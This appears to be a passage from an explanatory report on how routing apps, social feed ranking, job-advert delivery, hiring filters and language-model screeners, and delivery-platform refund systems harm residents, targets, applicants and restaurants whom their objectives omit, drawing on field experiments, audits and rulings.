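In this simulation, traffic moved towards highways and main roads, which make up about 6% of the network, so people on quiet side streets were not the ones who lost out. Cornacchia and colleagues worry instead about the neighbourhoods next to the busier roads, often on the edge of the city. Their method may partly explain the shift. They requested routes for future dates so that the services would rely on typical traffic, without accidents or roadworks. An app with live data is most likely to send people off the highway when there is an accident or roadworks.

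The simulation also estimates only what the traffic gave off in each street. Carbon dioxide emissions on a road segment tracked noise, particulates and nitrogen oxides almost perfectly, so they are a fair guide to the traffic's overall output. Estimating harm would also require knowing how many people live on the street and how much of the pollution they breathe in.

### Simulations that include residents

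Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, came closer to the residents. They took about 19 million daily trips in the San Francisco Bay Area and assigned routes in three ways. In the first, each driver took the fastest route available, which is roughly what a navigation app offers. The second minimised everyone's total travel time,

Σ_a f_a · c_a(f_a),

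where f_a is the number of vehicles on road link a and c_a is the time each takes to cross it. The third minimised total fuel, replacing c_a with the fuel each vehicle burns. None of the three objectives has a term for the people who live beside link a. Kuncheria and colleagues measured some of those people's exposure separately, using zoning records and the locations of schools. Their results for San Jose were as follows.

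| | Fastest route for each driver | Least total time | Least total fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicle miles on residential streets | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Hours of delay on residential streets | 62 | 41 | 900 |
| Schools near medium or heavy traffic | 9% | slightly more | about twice as many |

The share of traffic on residential streets rose under both system-wide objectives in all four cities that Kuncheria and colleagues examined. This pattern resembles the one in the invented town above and is what the omitted-attribute theorem would lead us to expect. The fuel result deserves some caution because their fuel model uses only a vehicle's average speed on each link, so it ignores stopping and starting, which make up much of driving on residential streets.

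Some residents benefited when traffic was moved off the highways. In San Jose, disadvantaged districts hold 32% of the population but carried 40% of the vehicle miles when each driver took the fastest route, largely because these districts tend to lie near highways. The change reduced the miles driven in those districts. Anyone writing an objective to protect residents would still have to specify which residents it covers.

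A second Bay Area simulation, *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), looked at apps that change a driver's route during the trip. Among local roads that gained traffic in the morning peak, 440 kilometres were congested, meaning they carried more than three quarters of their capacity. The rerouting caused the congestion on 110 of those kilometres. San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont were the worst affected.

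Rerouting can also help the people who live nearby by taking traffic off their streets. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) models traffic, its exhaust and the air outside people's homes. In Schattdorf, a Swiss village with several parallel roads, residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide was highest when no vehicles changed route. It fell when 5% of vehicles rerouted in each six-minute interval, and raising the share to 10% or 15% made no further difference. High exposure on a cluster of streets in the south-west of the village largely disappeared. These results come from one model run for one summer evening, and in a village with a single main road, drivers would have no other route. But the study measures the right outcome, which is residents' exposure to pollution.

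### What people have measured on real roads

The largest field experiment is Google's six months of tests in ten US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The researchers picked about 100 congested road segments in each city and altered Google Maps to prefer alternatives with similar travel times and road types. They switched the change on and off for whole cities on alternating days. This is a better design than treating random drivers, because everyone shares the same roads. Fewer than 2% of trips received a different route. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the roads affected, including those that took the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

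Drivers who do not use Google Maps shared these small gains, so the experiment does measure effects on third parties, but only on those in cars. In Atlanta, the change moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh report speed, travel time and fuel for those roads, but nothing about the people who live on them. The preference for similar types of road probably protected residential streets, although they don't give figures for that.

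For a while, national statistics seemed to provide the missing evidence. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* (Metz, 2022) cites official figures showing that traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. Metz considered whether the growing number of vans was responsible, but vans made up only 15% of traffic on urban minor roads, and traffic-calming schemes should have reduced traffic. He concluded that navigation apps were the most likely main cause, since they give every driver the knowledge of back streets that only locals used to have.

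Five months later, the Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) removed most of the extra growth from the figures. It found, among other problems, that the 2019 sample of urban roads had contained a higher proportion of busy roads than the 2009 sample. On the corrected figures, minor-road traffic in Britain grew by about 11% between 2010 and 2019, much the same as on major roads. In London, the old series showed a rise from 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 to 10.4 billion in 2019, while the new one shows 8.0 billion in both years. Metz had noted that London's transport authority doubted the original numbers and that a review was under way. The correction removes the puzzle that apps were supposed to explain, but it does not rule out diversion onto particular streets, because a national total can stay flat while traffic moves from one street to another.

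Complaints about navigation apps come from particular streets. In 2017, apps sent so many drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that some residents could not get out of their driveways. *Routes of Health* (Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues, 2021) describes reports from Los Gatos, California, that app traffic had blocked the only evacuation route during a wildfire. Johnson and colleagues worked with five American communities that suspected navigation apps of changing their traffic. The communities first asked how they could be certain. Traffic counters record cars, but not why drivers chose a street. The companies know which routes they recommended, but few share that data with cities, and few places have local records that go back far enough for comparison.

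The City of Fremont, on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, told residents that about 40% of the cars on one stretch of Mission Boulevard were only passing through. It blamed navigation apps, but also a shortage of housing near jobs and the city's position between where people live and where they work. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* reports that in one test, Google Maps offered commuters a 28-minute drive through Fremont instead of 32 minutes on the freeway. In another, Waze sent drivers past a high school at about three o'clock, as students were leaving.

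The app was doing what its users wanted, and saving four minutes matters to a commuter. Fremont responded by banning turns at six places during certain hours, and an official told Government Technology that commuter traffic cutting through had fallen by 70% to 90%. The city had also sent police to enforce the bans and worked with the state on signals to control entry to the freeway, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any one remedy. It also doesn't measure how much traffic the apps had caused, because a turn ban stops all drivers, including those not using an app. ABC7 News adds that when traffic improved in one neighbourhood, the apps routed drivers through another.

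Fremont first tried raising the problem through a Waze programme for exchanging information with local governments, but a report by the City of Alexandria (2020) says that this did little. The apps stopped sending drivers through the residential streets only when the turn bans and slower traffic signals took effect. Waze knew about the problem once the city had complained through this programme, so in the terms of the first section, its response was either a trade-off in favour of drivers or disregard. The public record does not show which. The bans answer the design question by turning the residents' interest into a constraint that the routing software could already follow.

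### Feeds that rank by engagement

In a social feed, the person left out is often the subject of the post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for several hundred users in 2023 with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Each participant rated posts from both sets. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 46% expressed hostility to an out-group, compared with 38% in the chronological set. Participants said the algorithm's political selections made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those selections. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what participants said they wanted, hostility fell, but posts from the participants' own political side may have become more common.

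This is good evidence about what the ranking favours, because the comparison is within each person's own feed and differences between users cannot explain the result. But the researchers questioned only the readers and did not ask the targets of the hostile posts what happened to them.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on attitudes in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them down the feed for some participants and up for others. After ten days, seeing less of this material had warmed participants' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had cooled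 them by about as much. Random assignment makes the causal claim strong, but the outcome is a user's feeling about other people, not an action towards them.

An earlier and larger experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no such change. The researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation did not change significantly. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed removes the engagement objective without removing hostile posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed where hostile posts appeared in the feed.

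None of these experiments measured anyone other than users. This is partly a limit of the method, because a researcher can randomise what a reader sees but has no list of the people the reader might later insult, shun or attack. Creators are missed too, since an experiment on readers' satisfaction can improve the feed for every participant without recording whose work readers stopped seeing.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

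The gravest allegations therefore rest on case records. More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh after the army began a campaign against them in August 2017. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how far the posts had caused violence, and asked for an independent examination of that question. In November 2018, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence. Amnesty International, in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), also blamed Facebook's ranking system, arguing that it was built to maximise engagement and had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya.

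The Rohingya case only partly fits the definition of harm from correct compliance. Facebook's rules already banned hate speech, so the specification protected the Rohingya on paper, and leaving banned posts up was a failure to carry out that rule. The ranking system, however, may have followed its objective correctly when it ranked those posts highly because people reacted to them. Poor enforcement and ranking probably combined to cause the harm, but nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects, and Facebook's admission did not cover the claim about ranking.

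Reuters reported in 2018, in *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar*, that the journalist Aela Callan had raised the problem with a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. In May 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at the company's headquarters that Facebook risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Both warnings came more than two years before the army's campaign, so it is hard to describe the Rohingya as people the company had never considered. We would need internal records from those years to tell whether the company gave their safety too little weight or never seriously considered it. The warnings were also about hateful posts in general, and they would count for less against the engineers who set the ranking objective if nobody passed them on.

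In November 2021, gunmen in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, shot Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his house after Facebook posts named him and made accusations against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, and the human rights researcher Fisseha Tekle petitioned Kenya's High Court in December 2022, alleging that Facebook's ranking had promoted hateful and violent posts during the war in northern Ethiopia. Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement and that it invests heavily in removing them. It also disputed the Kenyan court's power to hear the case. The court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but a trial would still have to determine what, if anything, the ranking contributed.

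Abrham Meareg says that he reported the posts before his father's death. If so, Meta had information about the danger to his father in the form of a complaint that named him, but this doesn't establish whether anyone there read it in time.

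## Audits and surveys of hiring systems

Facebook decides who sees a job advert much as it ranks posts, by predicting how each person will respond. Someone who never sees the advert cannot apply and will probably never learn that it existed. If someone does apply, the employer's software may reject the application before anyone reads it, and some employers now use language models to read CVs or conduct first interviews. Hiring is easier to study than feeds because researchers can write their own adverts and applications, change one detail and compare the results.

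### From neutral settings to an uneven audience

An employer who advertises a job on Facebook supplies the text and an image, sets a budget and says who may see the advert, perhaps every adult in the country. The employer also chooses a goal, such as clicks on a link to the vacancy. Whenever a space opens on somebody's screen, Facebook runs an auction between the adverts aimed at that person. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the winner is the advert with the highest

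total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants. Facebook's software usually also places the bids, within the employer's budget. An advert with neutral settings can therefore reach an uneven audience because either the predictions or the prices of reaching people differ between groups.

The effect of price is less obvious. Suppose a click is worth £1 to the employer, and 2% of men and 2.5% of women who see the advert will click. Showing it to a man is then worth 2p, and showing it to a woman is worth 2.5p. If other advertisers offer 1.5p for a man's attention and 3p for a woman's, the employer wins all the men and none of the women, even though the women are more interested. (The figures are invented and ignore the quality score.)

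For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries and aimed it at men and women alike. About 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. They concluded that other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so a system designed to keep the cost of views low spent more of the budget on men.

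In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by targeting the same audience with the same advert at daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of viewers at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. Only the budget differed, so a small firm may reach proportionally fewer women than a large one because it has less to spend.

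To isolate the predictions, Ali and colleagues kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the content. They ran all the adverts in a comparison at the same time, since men and women may use Facebook at different hours. In one test they made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The adverts still reached different audiences. Viewers could not have reacted to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images itself.

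Ali and colleagues used the same method on job adverts and found large differences in who saw them. With identical targeting, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for an advert for timber industry work, 85% female for one for supermarket cashiers, and 75% Black for one for taxi companies. These were the most extreme results from a small set of adverts. The figures for race are less direct because Facebook does not report it. Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with white voters from one group of districts and Black voters from another, and inferred race from where the advert appeared. About a tenth of the views fell outside those districts.

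An advert for forestry jobs may reach mostly men because more men are qualified. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) ruled out this explanation by comparing pairs of adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a more male audience than the Instacart one. The same test on LinkedIn found no such difference.

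### The Dutch and French findings against Meta

The campaign group Global Witness has run simpler tests with real vacancies. In the UK in 2021, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for a nursery nurse advert and 77% for a psychologist one. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes further tests in France and the Netherlands. The group specified only that viewers must be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and it chose website visits as the adverts' goal. Prakken d'Oliveira, the lawyers for the complainants in the Dutch complaint that followed, said the audience was 97% female for receptionist adverts and 96% male for mechanic adverts.

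These tests ran for only two days at a time and lacked some of the controls that Ali and colleagues used, but the comparison between jobs is itself a control. With the same settings in the same country, one advert's audience was 96% male and another's was 5% male. Neither the targeting nor the general make-up of Facebook's users can explain that difference.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had committed *indirect discrimination* by gender, in which a neutral rule or process puts a protected group at a disadvantage (the US term is disparate impact). According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the reasoning, showing people job adverts is a service, and Dutch law forbids discrimination in services. Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. Meta also had a duty of care to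 monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and had not shown that it did so.

The ruling is limited evidence about how the algorithm works, because the Institute did not examine the system's inner workings. It left Meta, which holds the data, to explain the results, and was not persuaded by Meta's explanation. Meta did acknowledge that gender can be an input, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The algorithm also learns from clicks, so an early difference in who clicks can grow as the system shows the advert to more people like those who clicked.

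France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company until January 2026 to report what it had done. Meta replied that it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Neither decision is legally binding. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants, reports that the algorithm had not changed. It also says that Meta had disputed Dutch jurisdiction throughout and that the Dutch institute found no discrimination by age.

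Meta's earlier defence was that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that this restriction covers the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. Global Witness had not asked Meta to show its adverts to men, so the restriction does not answer its complaint, though it would answer one about employers who do ask.

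### What a correction costs

After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts, Meta built a system that compares the people who see an advert with the people who were eligible to see it, and adjusts the bids to narrow the difference. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension with a hair-product advert that they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women. Advertisers switch the system on by declaring what an advert is for, so the researchers ran the same advert under different labels, each with three audiences. Without a label, 60% to 65% of the views went to Black users. With the housing label, the share was 43% to 44%, close to the 42% that the researchers estimated for the eligible audience. With the employment label, it was 55% to 60%, which missed the limit that the settlement sets for housing.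 This suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where no settlement required one, although a test with one hair-product advert cannot show how real job adverts fare.

Even the housing version leaves people out in a new way, because the settlement counts views rather than people. If the system showed an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its views would count as balanced. Across 36 paired tests, the correction cut the average number of people an advert reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw it less. A method that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

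### Judging the advert audits by the four questions

An advert's audience can be uneven because the system followed its instructions correctly or because it made an error. The clearest case of correct compliance is the price effect, in which the employer wanted views or clicks for as little money as possible and the system bought them where they were cheap. Facebook also complied if it accurately predicted that fewer women would click, but if it underestimated women's interest, the prediction was an error. Delivery audits seldom show whether the prediction was accurate, because women who never see an advert cannot click on it.

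The employer measures clicks and cost, which don't account for the people who never saw the advert. Facebook's reports break down viewers by gender but not by race, so an attentive employer could notice that women were missing, but not that Black or white users were. Meta (then Facebook), which runs the delivery system, can hardly say that it never considered these people. By 2019 the US housing department had sued it over discriminatory advertising, and the company replied that there was "no evidence" its delivery system played a part. Since then, leaving the system unchanged has been either a trade-off or disregard for the people left out.

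Meta has shown with housing adverts that it can design its system to narrow differences in who sees them. It is harder to decide which group an advert's audience should be compared with. Gupta Wessler, a law firm that brought a complaint for women truck drivers, points to a driving job advert whose audience was only 6% women, although women were 54% of the users interested in job hunting. Job hunters are a better comparison than all users, but not all of them want to drive a truck. The choice of comparison can also reverse how a result looks. In India, only 39% of the people who saw a psychologist advert were women, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Women are a minority of Facebook users there, so 39% may well be more than their share of users.

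No audit has followed people who did not see a job advert to find out whether they missed out on a job. Global Witness took the vacancies it advertised on Facebook from the job site Indeed, so a woman who never saw one on Facebook could still have found it on Indeed if she was looking.

### Filters on career gaps

Screening rules are easier to judge than predictions because the employer writes the rule and the software applies it literally. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives and 8,720 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany for *Hidden Workers* (2021). They define hidden workers as people who want a job or more hours but whom hiring processes tend to pass over. About half of the workers in the sample had since found work.

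In the survey, 63% of employers used a recruitment management system. Some used it to rank or filter applicants for middle-skills jobs, which usually need some training but not a degree. Of these employers, 48% said the system filtered out people with employment gaps of more than six months, which means a recruiter never sees their applications.

The employers adopted the rule because they believed that people with recent experience were more likely to have up-to-date skills. They couldn't observe skills directly, so they used recent employment as a proxy. But the dates on a CV don't show whether somebody had a difficult pregnancy, nursed a sick husband or moved because the army had posted their spouse elsewhere. A rule that requires a particular civilian certificate has a similar effect on veterans who learned the work in the forces.

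A filter that rejects applicants with a long employment gap can even be a reasonable predictor of who would do the job well. Suppose 200 people apply for a supervisor's job, and 90 of the 180 without a long gap could do it well, compared with 8 of the 20 with one. The filter removes the 20, so the recruiter reads fewer applications and still has 90 good candidates for one post. This improves every measure the employer keeps, such as the cost of hiring and the time it takes. Those measures leave out the eight good candidates who were rejected, because an employer does not record how well somebody would have done in a job they didn't get.

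A hiring rule can stay in place without anyone deciding again to keep it. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 72% of employers said they filled middle-skills jobs by reusing an old job posting or changing it slightly. Fuller and colleagues say that each hiring round adds requirements and seldom removes any.

Employers seem to know that their systems reject good applicants. When asked whether their own system screened out applicants who could do the job but did not match the exact criteria, 94% said yes for middle-skills jobs and 88% for high-skills jobs. These figures combine the answers "always", "often" and "sometimes", and for middle-skills jobs about three in ten employers said only "sometimes". Any selection method, including a human recruiter, sometimes rejects a good applicant. The question also covered every criterion in the job description, not just career gaps. Only employers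 with a recruitment system answered it, so the 48% who filtered on gaps amount to a little under a third of all employers surveyed.

The study relied on self-reports, and the researchers did not inspect software settings or count rejected applications. The executives answered in January and February 2020, before the pandemic had changed hiring, and the workers answered in May and June, during it. Accenture, which advises companies on their workforces, was a research partner and supplied two of the four named authors. Fuller was a paid member of one of Accenture's programmes. These ties matter most for the claim that companies profit from recruiting hidden workers, and less for the gap filter, which employers had no obvious reason to invent.

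### Newer evidence on gaps

A field experiment has since tested how employers respond to career gaps. For *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, Kristal, Nicks and colleagues (2023) sent 9,022 applications to UK employers. Some CVs gave the dates of each job, and others gave only the number of years worked. CVs without dates received about 15% more callbacks than dated CVs that showed a gap, and about 8% more than dated CVs with no gap.

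An application form could easily ask for years worked instead of dates, so the experiment supports a yes to the design question. But it could not show whether software or a person had turned an applicant down, and recruiters may hold gaps against people too. Without the filter, a recruiter would read carers' applications but might still reject them. The fairest comparison is with a recruiter who sees the years of experience first.

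A lawsuit from July 2026 alleges a similar harm in layoffs. Meta employees say that the company used AI tools to choose whom to dismiss, and that this harmed people with disabilities or on medical or family leave. They argue that the tools gave people on leave lower scores because they had less activity to measure, according to *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (Curl, 2026). If so, the tools may have measured activity accurately, and the harm came from treating leave as poor work. This is only an allegation, and the judge declined to block the dismissals of the 26 people who had sued, remarking that "they were not in the rooms where it happened".

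The case also helps explain why such evidence is scarce. Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) notes that most US workers have agreed to settle disputes with their employer through arbitration. Because arbitration is confidential, other workers may never see evidence that a system disadvantaged one of their colleagues.

The gap filter clearly meets the compliance and design tests, but it is less certain that it meets the absence test. The usual checks would not reveal that an employer had overlooked carers. New York City's bias-audit law, for instance, compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, not by career history. However, employers who admit that their system screens out good people know that some applicants are losing out. Most of these employers probably see this as a loss to the company, though the survey did not cover this,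 and seeing it that way is different from having weighed the interests of somebody who spent a year looking after a parent.

### Language models as screeners and interviewers

A language model can read a whole CV, including any explanation of an employment gap, so it might treat carers better than a six-month gap rule does. Most studies have instead tested whether its assessment changes when the name on the CV changes.

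An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men scored lower than comparable white men. The differences amounted to about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger differences when they added realistic details to the task, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Ordinary prompts telling the models not to discriminate did not prevent this.

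Both results are biased predictions, which are errors rather than correct compliance, because an employer who asks for the best applicants does not want a model to add or deduct points for a name. Errors and correct compliance need different remedies. Karvonen and Marks reduced the difference to less than 2.5% by altering how the models represented race and gender internally, without changing the employer's instructions. That kind of repair would not help a carer whom a model rejected because the employer's prompt told it to reject applicants with long employment gaps.

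Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves, which harms people who write their own. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Employers do not want to select for this, but they could easily overlook it because few would think to ask who wrote the applications.

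Having a person make the final decision may not correct such errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

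The strongest study of language models in real hiring found that they helped applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

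Random assignment on this scale makes the result for the average applicant convincing, at least for jobs like these. The study also has the clearest baseline of any here, because it compared the AI with the human interview the company already used. It is weaker evidence about screening, because the AI only asked the questions. The average can also hide people who did badly. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and about 7% had technical problems. An applicant who would have been happy to talk to a person but wasn't offered the chance comes closer to being an omitted stakeholder than one who had a technical problem, which is a malfunction.

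### When many employers use the same filter

Being rejected for one job by a strict filter is a modest harm if other employers are looking for different things. The harm is much greater if they all use the same filter, and an employer cannot detect this by checking only its own decisions.

If 10,000 qualified applicants all apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them, the number rejected by all five depends on how much the rejections overlap.

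| How the employers screen | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated filters | 2,000 | 3 |
| One shared rule causes half of each employer's rejections | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| One filter for all five | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The chance of being rejected by all five employers is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, if their filters are unrelated, but if they share one filter, anyone rejected by the first is rejected by the other four. The middle row shows that systems can differ and still shut out the same people. If all five employers reject the same 1,000 people for a career gap and otherwise use unrelated criteria, those 1,000 are rejected everywhere and almost nobody else is.

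Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this effect *outcome homogenisation* in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the unrelated filters and 625 for the single filter. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data failed the same individuals more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large model, and depended on how the researchers had adapted it. The experiments used standard research datasets, so they show that the effect can occur but not how common it is in hiring.

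Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can also harm employers, who may make worse hires overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. As a simplified example, suppose an algorithm recognises a strong applicant 80% of the time and a human recruiter does so 70% of the time. If two firms share the algorithm, both overlook the same 20% of strong applicants. If each firm uses its own recruiter and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, both overlook only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3).

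It is much less clear how often real employers share a filter. Two companies can buy the same software and set different rules in it. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday alleges that employers using its system rejected him more than a hundred times, but one applicant's allegation is not evidence of how common the problem is. As a rough guide, if 48% of employers with screening software use the gap filter and choose it independently, an applicant with a long gap who applies to five of them has about a 2.5% chance of being blocked by all five. On average, two or three would block the application. The chance of being blocked by all five would be higher if employers in the same trade tend to copy one another.

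This kind of harm fits the definition of correct compliance unusually well, because each filter does what its employer asked. Even an employer who has thought carefully about carers may decide that one more rejection will do them little harm, because no employer's specification covers what the others do. Employers can change the design without abandoning the filter. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, suggest adding some randomness to such decisions. If each of the five employers in the example read a random tenth of the applications its filter rejected, an applicant whom the shared filter had rejected everywhere would have a 41% chance of being read by at least one employer. To count the people rejected everywhere, somebody would have to compare rejections across employers. The software's vendor may be able to do that, but each employer sees only its own applicants.

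## Records from customer service systems

A customer service system often settles a dispute after contact with only one side. When a customer tells a delivery app that the chips were missing, the app may refund the price and deduct it from the restaurant's next payment. Like a job applicant rejected by a filter, the restaurant takes no part in the decision. But the deduction appears in the restaurant's accounts, so a refund is easier to trace than a rejected application.

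Operators usually want a service system to resolve as many contacts as possible, keep the cost of each low, and follow company policy on refunds and security. They measure how many contacts ended without involving staff, how long each took and how customers rated it, but only for customers who got through.

Customer service records leave out several groups. Merchants and couriers may have to pay for a customer's refund. A man phoning for his elderly mother, or a widow closing her husband's account, may fail a security check meant to keep out impostors. People who are deaf or have no smartphone may be unable to use the service channel at all, so they never receive the satisfaction survey. Staff have to handle the calls that the software could not finish. A firm that judges its automated sales calls by the number of sales ignores the people who were interrupted and bought nothing.

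### From a complaint to a deduction

Uber Eats' *Managing order errors efficiently* and DoorDash's *Understanding Error Charges and Disputes* describe similar refund processes to restaurants. After a customer reports a problem, the platform looks at the type of error, the customer's refund history, the courier's record and, in many cases, a photo. Uber Eats sends some claims to a trained team, including claims from first-time customers and claims about expensive orders. DoorDash has staff review claims from customers who ask for refunds unusually often. The platform then decides whether to refund the customer and whether the restaurant should pay.

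| | Uber Eats | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant may pay for | Missing or wrong items, wrong orders | Missing or wrong items, wrong orders, poor quality |
| Platform usually pays for | Late, cold, damaged or poor-quality food | Late or cold food, couriers who don't turn up |
| Restaurant does not pay if the customer reports the error | More than 96 hours after ordering | 72 hours or more after delivery |
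| Time to dispute a charge | 30 days | 14 days, or later through the support team |

If a $10 dish is missing, DoorDash charges the restaurant $10 plus tax. For less serious faults, the charge can be as low as a quarter of the price. Uber Eats keeps its full service fee even when it takes back the price of the food from the restaurant. When a customer dislikes the taste, Uber Eats does not pass the cost to the restaurant, but DoorDash may. Deliveroo's *Why have I been charged for this refund* lists poor quality among the usual reasons for charging a restaurant.

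A restaurant has to notice the deduction and contest it if it disagrees. Kory Lau, who owns a café in Georgia, spends a couple of hours on this every Monday, according to *Restaurants say they're bearing the brunt of delivery chargebacks* (Restaurant Business, 2024). He estimated that he gets his money back about 60% of the time. That is a high rate for charges that had supposedly been checked already, though it is one owner's estimate and covers only the charges he chose to dispute.

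Many charges are not worth disputing. The co-owner of a burger restaurant in New Jersey said that a single dispute sometimes took 20 minutes on the phone. Suppose the charge is $10, the chance of winning is 60% and an employee costs $20 an hour. A 20-minute dispute then recovers $6 on average but costs $6.67 in wages, so a sensible owner accepts the charge. A platform that judges its accuracy by the number of successful disputes will therefore miss many of its small mistakes.

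DoorDash also temporarily disables the dispute button for stores that use it very heavily, usually for no more than 72 hours. The limit presumably discourages restaurants from contesting everything, but a restaurant that gets a run of false claims is more likely to reach it. Restaurants have 14 days to file, so the limit should delay most disputes rather than prevent them.

### When a wrongful charge is an error

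Whether a deduction counts as correct compliance depends on the platform's rules at the time. From at least 2016, Uber Eats' contracts in Australia allowed it to refund a customer and take the money from the restaurant even when the restaurant might not have been at fault. *Uber Eats amends its contracts*, an announcement by Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, reports that the company agreed to hold restaurants responsible only for matters within their control and to consider their disputes. It was due to finish the changes by December 2019.

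Suppose a courier loses a bag of food and the app charges the restaurant. The system would have worked correctly under the old contract but made an error under the new one. The restaurant loses the same amount either way. Preventing the error requires better ways of finding out who was at fault, whereas preventing the loss under the old contract required rewriting the contract.

Most of the American complaints look like errors. Lau blames couriers who pretend to collect an order and keep the food, and DoorDash told Restaurant Business that it will not charge restaurants for something outside their control. If both are right, the charges broke DoorDash's own rule.

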